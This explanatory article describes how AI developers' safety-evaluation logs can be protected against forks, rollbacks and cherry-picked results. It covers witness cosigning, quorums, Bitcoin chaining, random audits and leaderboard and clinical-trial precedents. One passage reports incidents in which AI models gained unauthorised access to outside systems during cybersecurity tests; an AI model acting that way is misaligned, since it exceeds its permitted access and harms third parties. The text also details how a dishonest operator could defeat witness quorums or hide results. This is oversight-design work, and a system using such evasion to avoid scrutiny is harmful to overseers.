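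### Rolling the log back

The developer can also hide entries without writing new ones, by showing a reader an earlier valid state of the log, such as the four-entry checkpoint. This is called a rollback. The checkpoint's signature and stamp are genuine, and the inclusion proofs for entries 1 to 4 still work. A reader who had already seen six entries would notice that the log had shrunk, but a new reader would have nothing to compare it with.

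A fresh timestamp doesn't solve this, because the developer can have the old checkpoint stamped again today. The new stamp would show that the checkpoint exists, but not whether it is the latest. This problem is easy to overlook. Valsorda's original code for *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, a guide to running a public directory of encryption keys, left out the check that stops a log from hiding entries behind an old checkpoint. He suggests adding about 15 lines of code to check the dates on signatures from independent witnesses.

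If the developer adds a different entry 5 after rolling the log back, the rollback becomes a fork.

### Why a fork is hard to undo

Once the auditor has the checkpoint with root n, it will reject any later checkpoint that doesn't extend that one. The board will likewise reject any that doesn't extend the checkpoint with root n′. As long as both keep checking, the developer therefore has to continue both branches, add later records that are consistent with each, and never send either reader the other's branch.

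*Building Secure File Systems out of Byzantine Storage* (Mazières and Shasha, 2002) called this property fork consistency. The paper describes a scheme for people to share files on a server that none of them trusts. In the simplest version, users sign the whole history of the file system each time they read or change a file. Before signing, each user's software checks that the user's own last action is still in the history.

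*Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (Li, Krohn and colleagues, 2004) describes what happens when a file server hides one user's change from another. User A changes a file, but user B is shown the old version. A has now signed a history that ends with the change, and B has signed one that ends with reading the old file. Neither history extends the other. From then on, A will sign only extensions of the first history, and B only extensions of the second. If the server shows either user something the other did later, their software will detect that the history has forked.

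A server that hides one change therefore has to hide all the later ones too. Mazières and colleagues intended this, because it turns a subtle failure into one that people are likely to notice. Two coworkers who have seen none of each other's work for a week will probably mention it.

Li and colleagues report a proof that SUNDR has this property if its signatures and hash function are sound. They also explain why no system can do better without a trusted party online. If A changes a file and logs out before B logs in, and B doesn't know whether A logged in, the server can discard the change without B noticing.

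An auditor that only reads a safety log adds no entries whose absence the board could notice. Suppose instead that the auditor adds a signed entry every month with the latest root it has seen. After a fork, the developer can't copy that entry into the board's branch, because the root wouldn't match. The board would stop receiving the auditor's entries, and if it expected one a month, it would know within a month that something was wrong.

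Li and colleagues suggest automating this with a "time stamp box", a trusted machine that updates one file every five seconds. Users who can all see its latest update know the server can't have separated them for more than five seconds. The box can limit forks, as a TSA can't, because it writes to the log and accepts only one history.

### Comparing checkpoints

Neither the auditor nor the board can find the fork alone. *Gyokuro* (2026), a design for private database lookups, notes that protection against split views always needs outside support, such as monitors, a blockchain or contact between users. The simplest method, which cryptographers call gossip, is for readers to send each other their checkpoints. A checkpoint is small enough to email. Here both checkpoints give a size of six but have different roots, which can't happen in an honest log.

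The two readers should compare the whole root, which is 64 characters long if the log uses SHA-256. If they read only the first ten characters over the phone, the developer could make those match by trying about a million salts on each branch.

Checkpoints of different sizes are harder to compare. Suppose the auditor has a checkpoint for six entries and the board has one for nine. If the two come from conflicting histories, the developer can't produce a valid consistency proof between them, but it can claim that its server is down, and a missing proof doesn't establish a fork. If the board has the hashes of its nine entries, it can compute the root of the first six without the developer's help and show that its nine-entry checkpoint extends that root. If the auditor's signed checkpoint gives a different root for six entries, the developer has signed two conflicting histories.

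If two readers hold different signed states of a log for the same period, anyone with the developer's public key can verify the conflict without trusting either reader. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026), which describes a protocol for detecting forks, calls such a pair a publicly verifiable "Proof of Misbehavior". A reader can't make up a conflict to frame an honest developer, because that would require the developer's private key.

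Conflicting checkpoints don't show which score is right, or whether there is a third branch. They also don't show that the developer forked the log on purpose, because someone may have stolen its key or its software may have failed.

### What happened with website certificates

Certificate Transparency has used public logs of this kind since 2013. A forged certificate lets an attacker impersonate a website. Companies that issue certificates therefore record them in the logs, where website owners and their monitors can look for certificates nobody authorised. Major browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with signed promises from log operators, usually two, to include it in their logs.

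A dishonest log operator could show browsers a branch containing a forged certificate and show monitors a branch without it. Laurie and colleagues expected people to detect this efficiently by comparing roots and consistency proofs.

Monitors have caught accidental forks in this way. *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (Ayer, 2017), posted on 28 February, gives two signed checkpoints from a log run by the company Venafi, one for 90,161 entries and the other for 90,167. The log could not produce a valid consistency proof between them. Venafi traced the problem to a rollback during an Amazon outage, when its system restored a backup that was almost five hours old and signed a checkpoint that conflicted with the existing log. Nine monitors received the bad checkpoint in the two minutes or so before Venafi stopped the server.

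Venafi said it had lost no certificates. Ben Laurie argued that the log should keep its approved status if Venafi could show that every certificate under the bad checkpoint was now in the log. Ayer disagreed, because an operator can't take back a checkpoint it has signed. Any monitor that came across this one would raise an alarm unless its software had a list of exceptions that included it.

Three years later, the operator Trust Asia made a test copy of its system and mistakenly connected part of the copy to the live system. In the thread *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* (Ayer, 2020), another observer listed the checkpoints he had collected. The log had signed one for 228,935 entries and, a third of a second later, one for 454,600. The real log had passed 228,935 entries two weeks earlier, and the checkpoint for that size had the wrong root. Chrome's team decided to retire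 the affected logs.

A small hardware fault can end a log. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes a log of more than 65 million entries in which a single flipped bit made the entries permanently inconsistent with the signed root. The operator could not repair the log without breaking the hash function.

An AI developer whose log shows two histories could also blame a bad backup, and the explanation might be true. Regulators could follow Chrome, which withdrew the status of Trust Asia's log even though the operator had explained the accident. The developer would then have to start a new log under a new key, and readers would know not to rely on the old one from the fork onwards.

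The forks at Venafi and Trust Asia were discovered because the operators sent the conflicting checkpoints to monitors. An attacker would show the second branch only to the victim's browser. According to Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023), browsers have no obvious way to find and contact one another. The IETF abandoned its attempt to write a document on gossip, and the post reports no known browser implementation of the idea. *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that gossip is still neither standardised nor deployed. It proposes that monitors, rather than browsers, compare checkpoints with one another and jointly sign the ones that don't conflict.

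In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz and Künnemann (2026) used automated proofs to study gossip in which browsers send their checkpoints to an honest monitor. They found that the monitor could correctly attribute a fork to the log but could not prevent it. The monitor also could not tell whether the company that issued the certificate had done anything wrong, because a checkpoint doesn't contain the certificate. Similarly, the auditor and the board would know from two conflicting roots that the log had forked, but they would have to show each other their entries to learn that the disagreement was about a score.

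### When readers can't compare

Certificate logs are public, and Kong and colleagues count 13 organisations that run monitors. A developer's confidential safety log may have only two or three outside readers, so the developer could fork it with much less risk of being caught.

Suppose each pair of readers has a 10% chance of comparing checkpoints, independently of other pairs. If there are only two readers, they have a 10% chance of discovering a fork between them. If there are 20 and the developer shows a false branch to just one, a comparison with any of the other 19 would expose it, so the chance rises to 86%.

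A confidentiality agreement can prevent auditors from comparing checkpoints and discovering that a log showed them different histories. An auditor may not be allowed to tell anyone that the audit exists, and two auditors of the same company may never learn of each other. But a checkpoint reveals only the number of entries and a root hash, so a developer can let readers exchange checkpoints while keeping every record secret. *Auditing Key Transparency*, by Galicer, Meunier and Lewi, describes how Cloudflare checks WhatsApp's log of encryption keys without seeing users' names, phone numbers or keys. If even the number of entries is sensitive, the developer can limit the exchange to a few named readers. Anyone relying on an audit should ask whether the auditor's contract allows checkpoints to be exchanged.

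Readers also need a way to reach each other that the developer doesn't control. If the auditor and the board exchange messages only through the developer's document portal, the developer can swap the checkpoint in each message for one that matches the recipient's branch. Kucherenko and colleagues study this problem in messaging apps, where the company that runs the log also carries its users' messages. Signing the messages helps only if users already have each other's real public keys, because otherwise the company can hand out fake ones.

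They conclude that users need to communicate outside the app whenever one of them loses a key and has to replace it. If the company is honest, Fortress needs only one such exchange per replacement, such as one user scanning a code on a friend's phone in person. The user's other contacts accept the new key only after a majority of the people around that user confirm it. The protocol also assumes that everyone is online for every update. A handful of auditors can't form that kind of network, but they can do something simpler, such as exchange phone numbers before the audit starts.

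Some readers can't contact anyone. In *Follow up from weekly meet* (2026), a message to developers of transparency logs, Dahlberg gives the example of the San Bernardino case, in which the FBI wanted Apple to write special software for one seized iPhone. A public log of Apple's software updates might have revealed such an update, but gossip would not have been enough, because the phone was isolated. An auditor who must read the log in a locked room, without a phone or an internet connection, is just as isolated. To rule out a fork, that auditor needs a checkpoint already signed by independent witnesses.

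## How cosigning witnesses hold a log to one history

A witness is an independent party that signs a log's checkpoint only if it extends the last checkpoint the witness signed. An honest witness may therefore sign the 14% branch or the 27% branch, but not both. An auditor working offline can bring a list of witnesses' public keys, count the valid signatures on the checkpoint and reject it if there are too few.

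Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, proposed witness cosigning for any organisation whose signature many computers trust, such as a certificate issuer, a time-stamping service or a software publisher. The organisation sends each statement to its witnesses before releasing it, and readers reject statements that too few witnesses have signed. Someone who steals the organisation's key must also steal many witnesses' keys, or show the false statement to honest witnesses and risk discovery. Requiring witness signatures prevents readers from accepting the second branch of a forked log, whereas comparing checkpoints reveals the fork only after the developer has used both branches.

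Their protocol, CoSi, combines thousands of signatures into a single signature of about 100 bytes. In tests, 8,000 witnesses signed in about two seconds. They also tried it on a time-stamping service, where witnesses checked that the times on each batch of stamps were roughly right. Someone who stole the service's key could then backdate a stamp only within a limited window. Today's logs have far fewer witnesses and attach a separate signature from each.

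### Asking a witness to sign

*Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification from the Community Cryptography Specification Project (C2SP), describes how a log obtains these signatures, known as cosignatures. Suppose a witness last signed the developer's four-entry checkpoint, with root k. The developer has since added R and the decision to release the model, so the log now has six entries and root n.

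1. The developer sends the witness the old size, 4, the consistency proof, which here is the single hash m, and the signed six-entry checkpoint.
2. The witness checks that it knows this log and that the log's key signed the checkpoint.
3. It checks that the last checkpoint it signed for this log had four entries.
4. It takes k from its own records, hashes k and m together, and compares the result with n.
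5. It saves the six-entry checkpoint as its latest, then signs it together with the current time and returns the cosignature.

This witness will now refuse to cosign the board's branch. If the developer submits the board's six-entry checkpoint and gives the old size as 6, the witness finds two different roots for the same size and refuses. If the developer gives the old size as 4, the witness refuses and replies that it has already signed a checkpoint with six entries. If the developer first extends the board's branch to nine entries, it can't produce a valid proof that connects n to the new root. The witness may keep any refused checkpoint validly signed by the log, because it might be evidence of a fork.

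A witness can also refuse for a routine reason. If the log's record of the last size the witness signed is missing or wrong, the witness replies with the correct size, and the log can try again with the right proof.

The witness has to check the old size and save the new checkpoint in one uninterrupted operation. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could both pass the check against the four-entry checkpoint before the witness saves a new one. A developer could then get an honest witness to sign both branches.

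### The time on a cosignature

*Transparency Log Cosignatures*, C2SP's companion specification, defines the time on a witness's cosignature as the moment of signing. By cosigning, the witness attests that the checkpoint was the largest consistent one it had seen from that log at that time. If a witness signs the six-entry checkpoint at 10:05 on 3 March, R existed by 10:05 according to that witness's clock. The log may have had more than six entries by then, since the developer may not have sent the witness the latest ones.

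The time in a cosignature is more useful against rollbacks. Unlike a TSA, a witness that has signed a six-entry checkpoint won't sign the earlier four-entry checkpoint again, so readers can require recent cosignatures, say from the past day. An honest log with nothing new to add can still meet this requirement by resubmitting its latest checkpoint, which the witness will sign again with a new time.

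A cosignature's security depends on its signature scheme. The older of the two types in the specification uses Ed25519, which relies on an elliptic curve of about 256 bits. Valsorda thinks the newly discovered weaknesses probably affect curves of that size. The specification recommends the other type, ML-DSA-44, for new systems. ML-DSA-44 comes from one of NIST's post-quantum standards.

### How many witnesses have to sign

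One witness isn't enough, because it might be dishonest or have its key stolen. Suppose readers have a list of n witnesses and accept a checkpoint only if at least q of them, the quorum, have signed it. Up to f of the witnesses might sign both branches.

To fork the log, the developer needs q signatures on each branch, or 2q in total. Each of the n − f honest witnesses signs only one branch, while each of the f dishonest ones can sign both. The developer can therefore collect at most (n − f) + 2f signatures, which is n + f. It can't fork the log if

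2q > n + f

With seven witnesses, two of them dishonest, n + f is 9, so the quorum has to be at least 5. A quorum of 4 would fail because the developer could show one branch to two honest witnesses and the other branch to two others, and have both dishonest witnesses sign each branch. Both branches would then have four signatures.

The quorum can't be too high either, because dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign. The log keeps running only if the honest witnesses can reach the quorum by themselves, so q can be at most n − f, which is also 5 in this example. Both conditions can hold only if n is greater than 3f, so tolerating one dishonest witness takes at least four witnesses, and tolerating two takes at least seven. Syta and colleagues cite the same limit from earlier research on how computers reach agreement. They note that with more than 3,000 witnesses, 1,000 working together couldn't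 fork a log.

Möller (2023), writing on the mailing list of Sigsum, an open-source log system, calculated the smallest quorum that meets both conditions for each number of witnesses up to ten. The results include 3 of 4, 5 of 7, 6 of 8 and 7 of 10. With three witnesses or fewer, all of them have to sign, so the log stops if one breaks down. Möller warned against a quorum of 5 of 8, which is a majority but fails if two witnesses are dishonest.

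A bare majority is weaker still. Dahlberg (2025) suggested that users of one Sigsum log require signatures from 8 of 15 witness devices. Möller pointed out that whoever controlled the log could fork it by also controlling just one of the devices. They could show one branch to seven honest devices and the other branch to the remaining seven, then have the fifteenth sign both, giving each branch eight signatures. Möller still considered the rule a reasonable starting point, because he thought the easiest attack might be a malicious software update, which could take over all 15 devices as easily as one.

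### Readers with different lists

The quorum rule assumes that all readers use the same list of witnesses. If the auditor trusts seven witnesses and the board trusts seven others, the developer can send each group a different branch. The fork succeeds even if all 14 witnesses follow the protocol. Möller (2022) described this possibility and called it somewhat pathological, but lists that only partly overlap can also allow a fork.

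Suppose the auditor and the board each require five signatures from their own list of seven, and four witnesses are on both lists. The developer can again get both branches signed without anyone breaking a rule. The three witnesses that only the auditor trusts and two of the shared ones sign the auditor's branch, and the three that only the board trusts and the other two shared ones sign the board's.

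| Witnesses on both lists | Dishonest witnesses needed for a fork |
|---|---|
| 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 4 or fewer | None |

When two witnesses are dishonest, a difference of one name between two readers' lists is enough to break the 5-of-7 rule. Lists are most likely to differ when a log changes its witnesses and some readers haven't yet switched to the new list.

Sigsum used to rely on each software publisher to tell users which logs and witnesses to trust, often as text to copy and paste, and users could easily end up with the wrong list. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes a remedy in which the project distributes ready-made lists with their quorum rules, each under a fixed name. The project should never change a released list, and publishes any new selection of witnesses under a new name. Two users of "sigsum-generic-2025-1" should therefore have the same witnesses.

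A developer's safety framework could list the witnesses, but the developer shouldn't choose them alone, since it could pick ones that would sign both branches. A regulator or standards body could publish one list for the whole industry.

Möller also suggested making forks harder by keeping a witness anonymous until the log had committed to a checkpoint, so that the log couldn't choose a branch to suit the witness. The C2SP protocol doesn't work this way, because the log contacts the witnesses and knows which one it is contacting.

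### Witnesses that fail together

An attacker may be able to take over several witnesses at once. Suppose one company runs three of the seven witnesses. Anyone who bribes or hacks that company controls three signatures, so n + f rises to 10. A quorum of 5 is no longer enough, since 2q is also 10. The developer can show each branch to a different two of the other four witnesses and have the company sign both, which gives each branch the five signatures it needs.

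Readers should therefore count each operator once, however many witnesses it runs. They should also check whether separate organisations rent servers from the same cloud company, install the same software updates, or depend on the developer for income. Rudberg acknowledges a weakness of this kind in Sigsum's own list, whose three witnesses belong to separate companies with the same parent.

A software bug can also defeat a rule that requires several logs. The code library sigstore-go checks signatures on open-source software. Its users could require a signature to appear in several logs, to protect against one compromised log. But versions before 1.2.0 counted entries rather than distinct logs, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026), so one compromised log could meet the requirement with several forged entries at different positions. The library had a similar flaw with Certificate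 Transparency logs. The related tool Cosign was unaffected, but only because it never requires more than one log.

This flaw involved logs, but software that counts cosignatures could go wrong in the same way. An example witness reply in the C2SP specification has three cosignatures under two names, both at the same web domain. Software that only counted signatures would count that operator three times.

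### What witnesses don't check

A witness compares hashes and doesn't read the entries. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* from transparency.dev gives the example of a log of firmware, the software built into devices. A witness for that log couldn't tell whether the firmware was legitimate. Likewise, if the developer made up the 14% score, or left out a second test run that scored 27%, all seven witnesses would still sign.

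C2SP's cosignature specification lets cosigners make additional statements, for instance that they have copied the whole log or certified facts in its entries. The signature doesn't include these statements, so readers have to learn about them from the operator. If a developer calls its log "independently witnessed", readers should assume only that the witnesses checked how the log grew.

One cosignature also proves little about the log's past. A witness that has never seen a log has no earlier checkpoint to compare, so it accepts the first one without a consistency proof. If all seven witnesses first signed on 8 March, the developer could have rewritten every entry on 7 March. Möller pointed out that a reader with a single cosignature has to assume it may be that witness's first. Two cosignatures from an honest witness prove more, because every entry covered by the smaller checkpoint must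 still be in the larger one.

Möller didn't think this mattered much to someone deciding whether to install a software update. They need to know that a witness has seen the update's entry, so that nobody can later remove it unnoticed. Readers of a safety log often care about entries from months ago, so they need to find out when the witnesses started signing. The developer can help by keeping the early cosignatures and publishing them with later ones.

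Witnesses also treat logs with different names as different logs. The developer could run one log called "safety-A" for the auditor and another called "safety-B" for the board, and honest witnesses would sign both. This is why the one-slot rule specifies the log as well as the slot.

### Why monitors are also needed

A monitor reads the entries and looks for problems. In Sigsum, monitors warn the owner of a signing key if the log contains a signature the owner didn't make. For a safety log, a monitor could check that each official slot has one original entry, that the developer filled the slot before the deadline, and that the report the developer later published matches the hash.

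A monitor alone can check only its own copy of the log, so it needs witnesses to ensure that other readers have the same one. If the monitor and the other readers use the same witnesses with a large enough quorum, any entry one of them sees must also be in the log the others see. Monitors are still necessary, because a slot with two entries might otherwise go unnoticed even if everyone has the same log.

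The monitor can make up for a weak quorum among ordinary readers. If readers need q signatures and the monitor needs p, the developer can't show them different branches as long as

p + q > n + f

With 15 witnesses and a readers' quorum of 8, a monitor that requires 11 signatures can tolerate three dishonest witnesses, because any group of 8 and any group of 11 share at least four witnesses, so at least one of those shared is honest. In reply to Möller's objection, Dahlberg said that his own 8-of-15 rule was for users' software and that a monitor should apply the same list differently. C2SP's witness specification also says that monitors may need more cosignatures than other readers, but it does not specify how they would get them.

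A dishonest log operator could also give the monitor an old checkpoint, or a current checkpoint without the entries it covers. Recent cosignatures show that a checkpoint is current, but they don't help the monitor get missing entries, because an ordinary witness doesn't keep the entries and can't supply them.

Google's Chrome team plans to address this for a new kind of website certificate. *Welcome to mtcs@* (DeBlasio, 2026) describes a plan in which Chrome would require one signature from the certificate's issuer and another from a different organisation that keeps a copy of the issuer's log. If the issuer's servers fail, monitors can still read the copy. The details weren't final in April 2026, and the team expected the full launch in early 2027. An AI developer could similarly have another organisation keep a copy of its log, which would only need to contain hashes.

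### Witnessing a confidential log

The developer could keep every entry secret and still have the log witnessed, because witnesses don't need to see any safety records. For the six-entry checkpoint, the witness receives only the old size, the hash m and the signed checkpoint, which contains the log's name, size and root.

Some consistency proofs include the hash of a single entry, so the developer should salt short records here too. Witnesses also see how fast the log grows, and a sudden jump from 6 entries to 40 might suggest an incident. The developer can make such jumps harder to interpret by sending one checkpoint a day at a fixed time.

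An entirely secret log is difficult to monitor, though. Sigsum compromises by making the log public but keeping documents out of it. According to a poster by Möller, each entry consists of a 32-byte checksum, a 32-byte hash of the submitter's public key and a 64-byte signature. He lists "delayed vulnerability publication" among the possible uses, which is the purpose of Anthropic's ledger of security flaws.

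A Sigsum entry has no field for a slot's name, but the developer could create a separate key for each slot and list the keys in its framework. Anyone could then check that the key for "Model M, hazardous biology, official score" has exactly one entry. They couldn't read the report, so a monitor with permission to see it, such as a regulator or an evaluator working inside the company, would still need to check its contents.

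### Chaining checkpoints in Bitcoin

A developer can also prevent forks without recruiting witnesses, by using Bitcoin's rule that nobody can spend the same coin twice. Ordinary anchoring doesn't use this rule, so the developer can put root n in one Bitcoin payment and root n′ in another, and the network will accept both because nothing connects the two payments.

Todd explains the alternative with an invented currency exchange that has lost some of its customers' bitcoins. To hide the loss, it shows each customer a list of accounts that adds up to the coins it still has. Alice's list shows her correct balance but understates other people's. Wendy's list also shows her own balance correctly but understates Alice's, so neither of them notices anything wrong.

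His solution is the single-use seal, a digital version of the numbered seals on shipping containers. Someone can close each seal over one message, and nobody can feasibly produce valid proofs that the same seal was closed over two. A Bitcoin output, meaning a sum of money that one payment makes available for a later payment to spend, can serve as a seal because its owner can spend it only once. For a safety log, the method would work like this:

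1. Before the log starts, the developer publishes the identifier of one output that it can spend. This is the first seal.
2. For the first checkpoint, the developer chooses a second output and hashes its identifier together with the checkpoint. It then makes a payment that spends the first output and contains this hash.
3. For the next checkpoint, it spends the second output in the same way and names a third.
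4. A reader starts from the first output and follows the payments to the latest checkpoint.

To fork the log after entry 4, the developer would have to spend the same output twice, once for each branch. The Bitcoin network accepts only one of the two payments, and the developer could replace that payment only by rewriting the blockchain.

*Catena*, by Tomescu and Devadas at MIT, describes a similar scheme that is practical for phones. Each payment has one output that holds a statement and another that the next payment must spend. A reader who sees that a payment has spent the previous output knows that no rival payment did, without searching the rest of the blockchain. In November 2016 the whole chain was almost 90 GB, but a Catena reader needed only the block headers, which totaled less than 35 MB, and about 600 bytes per statement. The headers grow by about 4 MB a year.

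They contrast this with Keybase, a directory of encryption keys that published its hashes in Bitcoin payments signed with a known key. If an attacker hid some of those payments from a phone that downloaded only part of the blockchain, the phone could accept one version of the directory without knowing that another existed.

Catena can issue one statement about every ten minutes, and readers should wait at least an hour before relying on it. That would be slow for a website certificate, but a safety log that publishes one checkpoint a day could easily work with it. Tomescu and Devadas put the fee at 7 to 12 US cents per statement at the time.

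| Method | What the developer needs for a fork | What readers have to agree on | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary anchoring | A second payment | No agreement prevents a fork | A few hours |
| Witnesses, 5 of 7 | Three dishonest witnesses | The log's name and key, the witnesses and the quorum | Seconds |
| Chained anchoring | Enough mining power to rewrite Bitcoin | The first output | About an hour |

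Chained anchoring fails if the developer gives the auditor and the board different first outputs, because the developer can then run two separate chains. Todd notes that readers have to get the correct first output only once. The developer could print that output's identifier in its published framework.

Unlike a witness, Bitcoin's miners don't check consistency proofs. The developer could alter entry 2 and put the new root in the next payment, and the network would accept the payment. Everyone would see the same altered log, and a reader would have to compare the checkpoints to notice the change.

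A stolen key does less damage here than it does to a TSA. The thief can't respend outputs the developer has already spent, so earlier checkpoints are safe. But the thief could spend the current output to add a false checkpoint or end the log. Someone who broke Bitcoin's elliptic curve could do the same.

### Public witnesses in late 2026

AI developers can already get a log witnessed, but most of the public witnesses are for testing. The website witness-network.org publishes lists of logs, and several witness operators automatically sign for every listed log. A developer can ask to have its log added to a list.

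- **IPng Networks**, which also runs certificate logs, operates a testing witness and a staging witness, the last step before full service. In late November its production witness was still under construction and had no launch date, according to IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency*. It has tested the staging witness with 50,000 logs and promises to support it until December 2029, though only on a best-effort basis.
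- **Google** had development and staging witnesses in April and was preparing a production one. Google tells users not to rely on the development witness for anything.
- **Geomys** runs a staging witness and warns that it is fairly likely to have bugs. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* adds that nobody gets a phone alert if it goes down.
- **ArmoredWitness** is a set of 15 small devices that Google's team built and gave to custodians around the world. transparency.dev counts them as a single "reputational unit", because one team is behind them all.
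- **Sigsum's list** has three production witnesses, run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis, the three companies with a common parent.

A cautious reader would count the ArmoredWitness devices as one witness and Sigsum's three witnesses as another. Two witnesses are too few for even the smallest useful quorum, 3 of 4, so a developer that wants a dependable 5-of-7 rule today has to recruit most of its witnesses itself.

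Recruiting witnesses shouldn't be expensive, since each one stores only one checkpoint per log and much of the software is free. Universities, audit firms and regulators could each run one. AI developers could also witness one another's logs, as Syta and colleagues suggested for certificate issuers. A competitor has little reason to help a rival hide a bad test result, but developers may share investors or cloud suppliers, so they shouldn't make up the whole quorum.

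## Records that are withheld or never made

With enough witnesses, the auditor and the board see the same log, and a monitor can confirm that the slot for the official score holds one report. That report may still be the better of two. Suppose the developer runs the biology test twice on 2 March, and the model scores 27% on the first run and 14% on the second. R describes only the second run. What readers can learn about the first run depends on what the developer did with the result:

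| What the developer did with the 27% result | What the witnessed log shows |
|---|---|
| Entered the report in the log as entry 4 but never disclosed the file | Entry 4 exists, and the developer has not opened it |
| Had a TSA stamp the report but never entered it in the log | Nothing |
| Never wrote a report | Nothing |

Readers can spot an unopened entry because a checkpoint gives the number of entries in the log, and an inclusion proof fixes each file's position. If the checkpoint covers six entries and a reader has files for all but entry 4, the reader knows that the developer hasn't released a file for that entry, but not what the entry contains. If the developer uses decoy hashes, entry 4 might not be a real record.

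The log doesn't show whether a report was stamped elsewhere or never written. To rule out both, readers have to know that the log is complete, meaning that it contains every record that ought to exist. They can't tell this from the log alone, so they need a second list, from another source or an earlier time, to compare it with.

Records can also go missing by accident. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which they believed the model could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across these in August while gathering files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models,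 and found a fourth incident, from January, in them. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. If Anthropic had kept a witnessed log of incident reports, the log would have held three reports on 30 July and looked complete.

### Auditing sealed entries

An auditor can check unopened entries without reading them all. Suppose the log has 200 sealed entries, of which 5 would damage the developer's case, and the auditor opens 40 at random. The chance that all 5 damaging entries are among the 160 that stay sealed is

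(160/200) × (159/199) × (158/198) × (157/197) × (156/196) ≈ 0.32

The auditor therefore has about a 68% chance of finding at least one. Opening 100 entries raises the chance to 97%.

| Damaging entries among the 200 | Chance of finding at least one by opening 40 | By opening 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 68% | 97% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |

A random audit is likely to expose a developer that regularly hides bad results, but it is likely to miss a single hidden result. The developer should therefore always have to open the most important entries, such as official test scores.

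The developer must not be able to predict or influence which entries the auditor will open. The auditor can first get a witnessed checkpoint for all 200 entries, then wait for a public random value and use it to pick the 40, by the same method as for picking test questions. If the developer can't produce the file for one of those entries, or says it has lost the salt, the auditor should count the entry as damaging. Otherwise the developer could hide the five damaging entries by saying it had lost their salts.

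A developer could also dilute the log. If it adds 1,800 trivial entries, the chance of finding one of the five damaging ones by opening 40 falls from 68% to about 10%. To prevent this, the log could show each entry's type, so that the auditor can draw all 40 from the evaluation reports. The auditor would still have to open some of the supposedly trivial entries to check that the developer had labelled them honestly.

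None of this helps if the developer kept the five damaging records out of the log. The auditor could then open all 195 remaining entries and find nothing wrong. A developer that expects an audit has a reason to leave such records out, since the auditor might open any record that is in the log.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

AI companies have already benefited from choosing which results to show. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and companies advertise their scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best-scoring one. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before it released Llama 4.

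The study combined several datasets, some already public and some from the leaderboard's operator, on 2 million of these contests. They covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers also collected 5,800 contests automatically in early 2025, along with the unnamed models' replies about their identity.

Picking the best of 27 scores raises the reported score even when the versions are all equally good. Suppose luck in the voting gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 will then be about 20 points above the models' true level on average, even though every vote is genuine. Some of Meta's versions were presumably better than others, and trying several before choosing one is ordinary product development, but readers can't tell how much of the published score is luck. Singh and colleagues add that the version on the leaderboard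 was not guaranteed to be the one the public could use.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. They disclosed this and said they began looking into the leaderboard after noticing that visitors saw Cohere's model less often than rival ones. To measure the advantage, they also submitted private versions of their own.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the findings. It said that any provider could submit as many models as it liked, so a company that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. It also said that it made no sense to publish scores for unreleased models that the public couldn't try. The first point addresses fairness between companies, but a rule that lets every company pick its best score still inflates the scores readers see. The second is a fair reason not to rank unreleased models beside released ones,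 but it doesn't explain why the site couldn't state how many versions a company had tried.

On a leaderboard, visitors keep voting after a model's release, which limits the damage because the new votes gradually reduce the part of the winning version's score that came from luck. A safety test that a developer runs only before release isn't corrected this way. Suppose the model in the invented case would answer 24% of all possible questions of this kind, which is above the 20% threshold. A run on 200 new questions has about an 11% chance of giving a score of 20% or less. With ten runs, the developer has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one score that it can publish.

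Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. They also found that the site had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models to visitors, although its official list of retired models included only 47.

Outsiders could count the versions Meta tested because Meta tested them publicly on someone else's website. If a developer runs its biology test 27 times in its own data centre, outsiders have no data from which to count the runs.

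### Registering the work before it starts

Medical researchers faced this problem decades before AI developers did. A company that runs ten trials of a drug and publishes the two that went well can make a useless drug look effective. Since 2005 the leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless its sponsor registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient. The registration lists the treatment, the planned number of patients and the outcomes the researchers will measure. Since 2007 US law has also required sponsors of many trials to post their results on the government's registry, normally within a year of the trial's end.

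Registration let researchers count the missing results, but it did not make sponsors publish them. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of them on time and 64% in total, leaving 1,523 with none. The US government had not yet fined anyone for this.

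Researchers also switch outcomes, registering one measure of success and reporting another. Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, found a different main outcome in 46 of 147 properly registered trials, or 31%. They could tell whether the change favoured a statistically significant result in 23 of those trials, and in 19 it did. The COMPare project, led by Goldacre, also counted secondary outcomes, and found discrepancies that called for a correction in 58 of 67 trials in five leading journals. In each of these cases the journal's editors and reviewers had access to the registered plan, so they could have caught the switch by reading it.

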